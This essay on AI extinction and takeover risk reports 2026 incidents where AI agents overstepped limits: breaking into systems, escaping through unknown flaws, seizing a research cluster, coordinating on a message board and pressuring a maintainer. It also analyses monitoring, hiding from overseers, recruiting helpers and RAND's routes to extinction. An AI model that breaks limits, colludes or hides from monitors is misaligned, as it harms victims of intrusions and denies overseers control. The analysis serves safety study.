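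By contrast, Anthropic found no evidence in its own incidents of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and thinks the cause was closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. Adrien Carreira, who helped investigate the July attack for Hugging Face, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

The lack of malice does little to settle the disagreement, because the theory never required any. Bostrom's machine takes the solar system apart without hating anyone. The test conditions are a better reason for doubt. The developers had told these systems to hack something, often with no legitimate way to succeed and with safeguards switched off. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. This is good evidence that ordinary users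 are much less likely to see such behaviour, but it is less reassuring about the underlying model, because anyone who can remove the safeguards can bring the behaviour back.

Misconfiguration best explains Anthropic's incidents, since its models had false information about where they were. It only partly explains AISI's incidents. It explains the July attack least well, because OpenAI had told the agents to use only the intended weakness, and they escaped through previously unknown flaws.

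Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% joined in. The agents that used the board were at most about 6% of those that OpenAI launched, but this low share may reflect how few agents found the board rather than how many would have refused to take part. Agents with solvable tasks also had less reason to look for it.

People found and stopped all these incidents, but often slowly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, and that the company failed to act on several warning signs. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI took another week to connect its agents to the attack, and by then the agents had also taken control of one of its research clusters. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and the two victims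 the company had managed to reach had noticed nothing. AISI shut down its runs within an hour of its alarm, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

Better monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI already had a system that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. The company calculated that the system's current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. This kind of monitoring works only while agents write down their plans.

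The incidents therefore support the first half of the theory much better than the second. Capable systems sometimes break limits to finish a task, even when their reasoning acknowledges those limits. None of these systems showed a lasting goal that would give it a reason to disempower or kill people.

### Developers' ratings and repairs

Developers generally rate the danger from their present models as small. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) claimed that the company's models had no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, only limited misalignment in particular contexts. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) rated the alignment risk from another model, Fable 5, as very low and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the company considers the risk higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

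Anthropic published that system card on 24 July, the same day its reviewers identified the three break-ins, so they probably had little effect on the rating. The company was also rating its own product. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the card for an earlier model, argues that some of that card's reassurance goes further than the evidence, but does not claim that the model is unsafe. Even an accurate rating of today's models would reveal little about systems built decades from now.

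OpenAI is now trying to use training to remove the causes of the July attack. Its new scoring checks how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and rewards it for stopping safely when a task is impossible. Other training teaches agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from one another. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI admits that future incidents may not resemble this one. The best sign of progress so far may be that Anthropic's newest model stopped by itself, though it did so in a single run and only after breaking into a company's system. Anthropic wants more tests before drawing a conclusion.

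### People who want mass death

Solving alignment would not remove the danger of people using AI to kill. A system that faithfully obeyed its user would be more useful to a murderer than one with its own goals. The Los Angeles Times reports that many AI researchers think the main danger is people, nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries.

Few groups are known to have attempted indiscriminate mass killing with biological or chemical weapons. In 1972, two students in Chicago planned to kill most of humanity with microbes and repopulate the world with a chosen few, but fled after members of their group went to the police. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which expected an apocalypse, had money, laboratories and trained scientists. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax in Tokyo, but killed nobody because it used a harmless vaccine strain. In 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway,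 killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

These cases suggest that lack of skill has protected people at least as much as lack of murderous intent. They also understate how many people have had such intentions, because someone who never gets close to an attack may leave no record. Both groups expected to survive, which would limit how much killing they wanted. But some killers are willing to die, such as the Germanwings co-pilot who deliberately crashed an airliner in the French Alps in 2015, killing himself and 149 others.

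AI could increase the danger by giving more people the skill needed for an attack that could kill everyone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one person in 100 million would kill everyone if they could, which is 80 people in a world of 8 billion. If one person in 10,000 had the necessary skill, and skill was unrelated to intent, the expected number of people with both would be 0.008. If AI gave the skill to one person in 100, the expected number would rise a hundredfold to 0.8, even though no more people would have the intent. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and a weapon capable of reaching everyone.

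Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, but harmful and useful research can look alike. Anthropic blocked a request for help with mutations that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful, but the same research could have contributed to a vaccine.

OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the hacking abilities of its July agents soon. Anyone can download an open model and try to remove its safeguards, and a company can block a request or cut off a customer only while the model runs on computers the company controls.

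## Whether an AI could kill everyone, and what it would need

In 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American institute that made its name in nuclear strategy during the Cold War, examined whether and how an AI could cause human extinction. Their paper, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, leaves aside whether an AI would have that goal.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer writes that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. The team then tried to disprove this by looking for ways AI could use nuclear weapons, disease or deliberate heating of the planet to kill every human being. Scenarios in which civilisation collapsed but some people survived did not count.

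The word "conclusively" sets a demanding standard. If three people can't describe a route that would certainly lead to extinction, that is weak evidence that no such route exists, and any route they do describe may still be very unlikely. Their reasoning is more useful than their verdict because it shows who would survive each kind of attack.

### Warheads, disease and heat

Vermeer's team expected some people to survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the usable farmland. Exploding them over the places with the most to burn would still raise less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, although less ash might also be enough to cause human extinction. Studies of harvests in a nuclear winter are better evidence, and they also suggest that some people would survive.

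The finding applies only to today's arsenals. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, agreed that existing weapons probably could not cause extinction. But The Debrief quotes him as saying that a country could build an arsenal that plausibly might, "if it really wanted to". An AI that controlled a country's industry could perhaps build such an arsenal within a century.

Disease might also leave survivors. In a world of 8 billion people, an illness that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team nevertheless judged that a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle is that some communities would cut themselves off once the deaths began and never catch it, so the AI would have to reach them in some other way. RAND could not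 establish that this was a likely route to extinction but could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the full report.

Vermeer's team did not think an AI could kill everyone by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. Unlike bombs or disease, the heat would reach remote survivors without anyone having to find them. RAND therefore called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, although it was unclear how an AI would play a key part in it.

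The hardest part would be hiding the emissions. In 2018, scientists found from air samples that someone was again making a banned gas that destroys ozone, although the extra emissions were only about 13,000 tonnes a year. Releasing 300 million tonnes over a century would mean 3 million tonnes a year, about 230 times as much. Governments would have years to find and close the factories, unless they had already lost the power to do so.

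### The four requirements

Vermeer is clear that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. RAND concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the aim of causing extinction,
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants,
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

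He thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

None of the AI systems in the incidents of 2026 showed any sign of having human extinction as a goal. That offers only limited protection, because a person could give an AI that goal, as the cult Aum Shinrikyo might have done with access to one.

AI is furthest from meeting the last requirement. No present system could run the mines, power stations and chip factories that it depends on. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, thinks AI could do so within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

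### Control of physical systems

Computers run most weapons, laboratories and factories, so an AI's hacking skill roughly indicates how close it is to controlling them. That skill improved very quickly in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network, built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At that point no model had finished Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of the computers that control industrial machinery. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that Mythos had done so by mid-May, in about three of ten attempts, but the site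 had not checked the figures against AISI's own publication.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder test, Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The attacker must gain administrative control of the research department's computers. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI published the following results in December.

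| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every run it completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which suggests, with 95% confidence, that it would succeed on this network at least 78% of the time. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the defences and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

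AISI also made the attack easier in several ways. It had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but no human defenders. A standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router let the attacker skip a stage. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. AISI considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because the models' behaviour was so new that they can probably do more than the test showed.

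A few months earlier, the outside evaluator Irregular had found clearer limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reported that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The systems that launch nuclear weapons are presumably among the best protected, and these tests do not show that a model could break into them.

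These tests also measure control of computers, while RAND's requirement is control of physical things. A model that takes over a research company's network can steal its files, and perhaps stop its machines, but it can't carry a sample from one room to another. For the disease scenario, RAND thinks an AI would need either human helpers or robots that can do many kinds of work. Good advice from a chatbot could make a human attacker more dangerous, but the AI still couldn't do the physical work itself. AI has advanced faster on this requirement in 2026 than on the other three, but only on the part that a computer can do alone.

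### Getting people to help, and staying hidden

An AI without robots would have to rely on people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

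The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI still beat the debaters after coaching, in which they practised against it and saw what it would have written in their place. Its advantage seems to come from volume, since it wrote 294 words almost instantly while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

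In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and talking with the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on giving after about four and a half months.

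This is strong evidence that AI can change opinions, but weak evidence that it could recruit accomplices. The participants had volunteered to talk, and giving a few pence to charity is easy and harms nobody. An AI planning to kill people would have to get particular people to do risky things and keep quiet about them. In AISI's July incident, an agent pressured a software maintainer, who refused.

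An AI that could talk to millions of people at once would find willing helpers more easily, but it would also reach people who would report it. Suppose it needs ten helpers. If each person it approaches is as likely to report it as to help, the chance of recruiting all ten before anyone reports it is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If people are nine times as likely to help as to report it, the chance is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A moderate improvement in persuasion or deception could therefore greatly improve the odds of a plan that needs many people. The odds would be better still if each helper saw only a part of the plan that looked harmless.

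AI seems to have improved much less at staying hidden than at finding and exploiting weaknesses. In Irregular's tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, against 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was clearly better at those other skills. Some of the known incidents of 2026 took months to discover, and there may be others that nobody has found. But a plot to build an industry or reach every isolated community would have to stay secret for much longer than a break-in.

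### Combining methods

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied to RAND's study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. He objects that Vermeer's team tested whether each of three methods alone would kill everyone, but gave no reason why a future AI would use only those three. He thinks they were trying to predict the plans of something vastly smarter than themselves.

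He is right that a list of three methods can't be complete, and that is a reason to be less confident in RAND's conclusion. But the same objection would apply to any list, however long, so it can't show that a workable method exists.

The full report accepts that a capable attacker might combine several methods, and that a disease might not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear attacks on the survivors followed. It also warns that a small population living among the ruins would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

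Combining methods helps an attacker less than one would expect from multiplying the survival rates, because many of the same people would survive both. If two disasters each spared one person in 10,000, and chance alone decided who lived, only 80 of 8 billion people would survive. But a community on a remote island might escape the disease because few ships call there, and escape the bombs because nobody considers it worth targeting. To kill those people, the attacker would have to look for them, which an intelligent opponent could do but a chance series of disasters could not.

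RAND's best answer to Barten is its list of requirements, because they also apply to combined attacks. An AI that had used disease would still need electricity to plan its next attack, and RAND expects that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. Until machines can maintain themselves, an AI that killed most of humanity would probably stop working before it could kill the rest.

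Barten's stronger objection is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, and the country surrendered. An AI might likewise take control after a show of force, or by manipulating the media and paying people with stolen money. It could then cause extinction by any means and at any speed, if that was its goal.

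The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could enforce its orders, so an AI would need something similar. But the example shows that RAND overestimated what a takeover requires. A takeover would also meet two of RAND's four requirements, because an AI in charge of governments and factories would control the physical systems and would no longer need to hide. Even the plan to heat the planet, which governments could otherwise detect and stop, would become feasible. It would still be unclear whether the AI needed human labour and whether it had any reason to kill people or let them live.

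### Takeover without extinction

Ryan Greenblatt, who also investigated the July attack, tries to answer the last of these in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, and estimates that about half of the people then alive would die and that the chance of human extinction within 300 years would be about 25%. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, so the figures are best read as an illustration of his reasoning.

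Greenblatt considers three ways people might die. The AIs might kill people to win or keep power, which he thinks has about a 5% chance of causing extinction. They might want people dead for its own sake, perhaps because of something odd in their training, and he gives that about 4%. He thinks the largest danger, at 15%, is that they would expand their industry until the planet was no longer habitable, for instance by boiling the oceans. RAND made the aim of extinction a requirement, but Greenblatt disagrees, because in this third case an AI that had already won could kill everyone without aiming to.

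Greenblatt doesn't put the danger from industry higher because people would be very cheap to keep alive. He estimates that protecting them would delay the AIs' expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. For AIs that expected to spread through space, this would cost less than a billionth of everything they could eventually gain. Even a very slight preference for human survival could therefore be enough. He thinks it about 85% likely that they would have one, either from their training or because they expected to bargain with others who cared, such as aliens. He also sees about a 20% chance that it would not be enough, for example because rival AIs were racing each other and none could afford to slow down. That gives

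0.85 × 0.8 = 68%

which he rounds to 70%.

The 85% is the weakest number in the calculation. A reader who commented on the essay could not put it above 10% to 15%, arguing that if developers had made AIs care about people even a little, the AIs would probably not have taken over. At 12.5%, the midpoint of that range, the 68% falls to 10%. If extinction still followed in the same share of the remaining cases, the chance that industry kills everyone would rise from 15% to about 45%, and the total chance of extinction would rise from about 25% to more than half.

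In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that billions of people would die while the rest lived on, because people would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil. They might defeat the AI early, or the AI might exterminate them to end the threat. He expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over. His argument is convincing for an AI that is only slightly stronger than its opponents. It is less convincing for one with complete control, since resistance would then pose little threat and give the AI little reason to kill anyone.

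Greenblatt thinks these disagreements should change few decisions, because a takeover would be terrible even if everyone survived it. But they matter when comparing AI with nuclear war. Carlsmith's original figures imply a 5.4% chance that AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone by 2070. If a quarter of such takeovers ended in extinction, the risk of extinction from AI takeover would be about 1.4%, and if three-quarters did, it would be about 4%. Even 1.4% is more than twice the nuclear experts' 0.55% estimate for extinction by nuclear war, but it depends on a chance of takeover that is itself a guess.

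## Why robots matter to the risk

Even an AI that had taken over every government would need people to keep it running. Its chips need electricity and cooling, and people currently mine the materials for the equipment that provides them, then make, move and repair that equipment. If the AI killed those people too early, it would soon stop working. This dependence argument is why RAND's requirements for extinction included the ability to keep running without people. Capable robots would remove that protection by doing the work instead. They could also serve as weapons, although as weapons they threaten cities and political freedom more clearly than the survival of the species.

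### One data centre without people

The chips in a large data centre begin as very pure quartz from specialised mines. Some companies turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and others etch circuits into them with some of the most complicated machines in the world. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) estimates that data centres could take more than a tenth of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips. It also estimates that China refines 80% to 90% of the world's gallium, silicon and rare earths. Cooling a large data centre takes millions of gallons of water a day.

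*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) puts the electricity industry's workforce at about 378,000, apparently in the United States alone, not counting the builders and manufacturers who maintain power stations and lines. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, but she knows of no detailed count. Among them, Timothy B. Lee mentions loggers, miners in Chile, and technicians who squeeze through crawl spaces to connect fibre-optic cables.

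If everyone died overnight, the power would fail long before the computer chips did. In the Straight Dope newspaper column *when the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, a power engineer named Una answered a reader's question with serious guesses about how long each kind of power station would keep running if zombies overran North America.

| Power station | Time it might run unattended | What would stop it |
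|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | Fuel bunkers run low, and alarms go unanswered |
| Gas | 1 to 3 days | Pipelines lose pressure |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | The controls require an operator to respond |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment fails |

Most power stations would stop sooner than this because they share a grid. When one shuts down, the others have to make up the lost power, and without operators to disconnect the failing parts, the failures spread. Nuclear reactors usually shut down automatically when they lose outside power, according to Quartz's *what happens to earth without humans*. Una expected most of the United States and Canada to lose power within 24 hours. Coal supplied half of American electricity then and supplies less than a fifth now, so the grid might last a little longer today.

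Data centres often have their own generators (Practical Engineering, 2022), but a site using 100 megawatts would burn about 650,000 litres of diesel a day, roughly twenty tanker loads. With two days' fuel in its tanks, it would shut down about three days after the last person died. It would lose contact with other sites earlier, because most telecommunications equipment has batteries for only four to eight hours. Restarting the grid would then be very hard, because the grid can't operate without a communications network, which itself needs power (*Talking After Lights Out*, 2021).

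An unprepared AI would last a few days, but one with a hydroelectric dam, spare parts and some useful robots might last years. Una thought that, with enough warning, surviving operators could disconnect power stations from the failing grid and keep them running. A hydroelectric station might then run until an essential part wore out, and a nuclear one for a year or more before it needed fuel. The AI would need robots to replace those operators. Its chips would be less of a problem at first. If 5% of them failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after 13 years.

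### Self-sufficient AI

In a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She prefers this milestone to AGI, a term whose definition she thinks people can too easily weaken.

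AIs could match people at all intellectual work and still not be self-sufficient. Companies might keep paying people to maintain power stations even though AIs could do the job with robots. If those people then died, there might be too few robots to take over. The AIs would also have to replace worn-out machines, find new materials when a mine ran out, and protect themselves from rare events such as the solar storms that can damage power grids.

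Cotra writes that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would destroy themselves as well. This is slightly too strong, since an AI with enough power and working chips to last several years could kill everyone first and then try to build the missing factories. But this would be an enormous gamble, because no one would be left to help if the AI failed to master any essential process.

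### Factories that copy themselves

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a complete copy of itself. This had seemed impossible because a machine that contained a full plan of itself would need a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann solved the problem by using the plan twice. One part of the machine, the constructor, builds whatever the plan describes. Another part, the copier, duplicates the plan without following it, and a controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. If the plan describes all three parts, the new machine can also copy itself. Living cells do something similar when they read and copy their DNA.

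Von Neumann imagined a machine surrounded by ready-made parts, but a real factory would have to make its parts from raw materials. In 1980, a NASA team studied whether a factory on the Moon could do this. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) contains the team's work. Freitas (1981) described a design that would grow from a 100-ton "seed" of machinery.

The main difficulty in building a self-replicating factory is closure, the share of its own parts that the factory can make. *Are self replicating machines feasible* puts the requirement at nearly 100%, for energy and information as well as materials. The factory has to make nearly all of its own parts and the tools that make them.

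Falling slightly short matters because the shortage recurs with every copy. Suppose a factory weighs m tons, makes a share c of its own mass, and starts with a stock of S tons of the parts it can't make. The number of copies it can build before the stock runs out is

S / ((1 − c) × m)

The table shows the result for a 100-ton factory with 1,000 tons of these parts.

| Closure | Outside parts in each copy | Copies before the stock runs out |
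|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 100 |
| 96% | 4 tons | 250 |
| 99% | 1 ton | 1,000 |
| 100% | none | no limit from parts |

If the factory doubled its numbers every year, even 99% closure would let it grow for only about ten years. Measuring closure by weight also makes it look easier than it is, because steel frames and motors make up most of a factory's mass, while the chips that control them weigh very little and are the hardest parts to make.

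*Self-replicating systems*, by the NASA engineers Vontiesenhausen and Darbro, proposed a 20-year programme to develop and demonstrate such a system. The NASA team hoped a self-replicating factory would be working on the Moon early in the twenty-first century, but nobody has built one there or on Earth.

No one knows how small a self-maintaining industrial base on Earth could be. It would need mines, refineries, chemical works, power stations, a chip factory, a robot factory, transport between them, and the machine tools to replace all of these. It could do without farms, houses and hospitals. It could also use older kinds of chips, which are easier to make, though the AI would run more slowly on them. Unlike a lunar factory, it could use what people left behind, including warehouses of spare parts and scrap metal from cities.

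Knowledge might be harder to replace than parts. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that very capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her point about money is convincing for chip factories, which are very valuable, but less so for their thousands of obscure suppliers, as the interviewer, Clara Collier, suggested. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do that work, so much of the disagreement is about how soon such robots will arrive.

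She also thinks a superintelligence might avoid the problem by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria achieve complete closure on a very small scale. But nobody knows how to run an advanced AI on anything like them, and Lee thinks the technology could take decades to develop.

### How far dependence protects people

An AI without robots could pay, deceive or force people to do its physical work. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. He thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, although he doubts that people would put up with it. Such an AI would have taken control of humanity's future, but it would need to keep its workers alive until they had built their own replacements. Its dependence on people can therefore delay extinction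 without preventing permanent disempowerment.

An AI's dependence on human workers would protect only the people it needed. If that were 50 million people, including those who grew the workers' food, it would be about 0.6% of the world's population. The AI could let everyone else die and still keep its machines running. Its dependence on people is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will cause extinction soon, but it gives little reason to doubt that AI could cause a global catastrophe.

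The number of workers needed also affects their power to resist. Tens of millions of people could strike or sabotage the machines, and an AI would struggle to watch or bribe them all. Cotra worries about the point at which only thousands or hundreds would be needed, because an AI might find that many willing helpers or coerce that many people.

The argument also assumes that the AI would want to keep running. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to survive, but a system whose goal was complete once everyone was dead would have no reason to continue. An AI that did want to survive could also overestimate its robots' ability to keep it running.

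An AI that didn't care about its own survival would have one less reason to hold back, but it would still have to kill the last survivors before its power failed, or use a weapon that kept working without it. Of the methods RAND studied, only heat-trapping gases would reach remote survivors by themselves, and the industry that made those gases would need workers.

People who use AI to kill do not need it to keep running afterwards. A cult like Aum Shinrikyo might want an AI to help design a weapon, and would not care if the data centres shut down after the attack. The dependence argument therefore does not apply to this danger, although the cult would have just as much trouble reaching everyone on Earth.

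### Robots as weapons

The person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone is not an autonomous weapon if a remote pilot chooses the target and decides when to strike. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

In Ukraine, both armies use huge numbers of small explosive drones, and pilots steer many of them by video from an onboard camera. Jamming can break the radio link, so both sides have a reason to add software that can follow a target after the pilot loses contact. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross sees autonomous weapons used more and more in combat. But public information often doesn't show how much a person decided in a particular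 attack.

Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, so one person can direct many of them. Stuart Russell has argued that autonomous weapons could let a few people kill a great many. An attack with 100,000 drones takes 100,000 people if every drone needs its own pilot, and any of them might refuse or warn somebody. The same attack takes only ten people if each can launch 10,000 drones. The UN human rights office has warned that weapons of this kind could become easier for armed groups and criminals to get.

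The cost of killing with drones rises with the number of victims. Suppose, using invented figures, that a drone costs $1,000 and one in ten kills somebody, so that each death costs $10,000. A group with $1 billion could kill 100,000 people. Killing a tenth of humanity would cost about $8 trillion, nearly three times what the world spends on its armed forces in a year. Killing everyone would cost more than $80 trillion, because the last people would be harder to find than the first. People can hide indoors or underground, and small drones can't fly far. Drones also don't spread from person to person as a disease does. This reasoning would fail if a self-copying factory could make drones at almost no cost, but an AI with such a factory would already have most of what it needed to survive without people.

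Autonomous weapons are a more immediate threat to political freedom because rulers who want to attack their own people need others to do it. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. Autonomous weapons would let a ruler attack without relying on soldiers who might refuse. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people. But until robots could maintain other robots, the dictator would still depend on mechanics, programmers and electricians, who could refuse to work.

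Large fleets of autonomous weapons would also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. An AI that broke into a fleet's control system would gain physical force it otherwise lacks, without having to persuade any soldiers. The fleet would still need people to maintain it, so autonomous weapons would increase the risk of a takeover more than the risk of extinction.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but the treaty has no protocol specifically on them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for negotiations on one before a review conference that began on 16 November 2026, and quoted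 a campaigner who spoke of "existential dangers". That phrase overstates the risk if it means extinction, but the danger to civilians is enough to justify rules.

Most countries wanted a binding agreement. In October, 163 states had supported a UN committee resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that favoured or would accept a protocol, even though it relies heavily on drones in its war. But the conference decided by consensus, so a single country could block an agreement.

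Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a treaty supporter's account of the final night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were considering a plan to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, "negotiate" had been replaced by "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The United States also opposed binding rules, as did Israel, according to ABC Color.

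The conference gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, expects their work to clarify which weapons the laws of war allow states to prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. At the end of 2026, however, countries had not agreed on rules or on whether any future rules would be binding.

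Løvold thinks states that want a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. Opponents of landmines did this and produced a treaty in 1997, but the United States and Russia never joined it. Even if both countries accepted a new protocol to the convention, a government could still use autonomous weapons against protesters at home, because the convention covers armed conflict and excludes riots and similar unrest.

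## How quickly AI capabilities could arrive

If the recent trend measured by the research organization METR continues, in two years AI will be able to complete software tasks roughly a hundred times as long as it can now. The government experts in Geneva have about the same amount of time to draft rules on autonomous weapons. But METR's measure mostly covers work that a computer can grade. Forecasts of AGI, meaning AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work, range from 2027 to mid-century or later.

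### The length of task AI can complete

METR's measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, and a model usually finishes several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has paid skilled people to attempt most of them. Each model tries every task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

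1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and a third of four-hour tasks.

| Model | Date | Time horizon (50% success) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
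| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about one working week |

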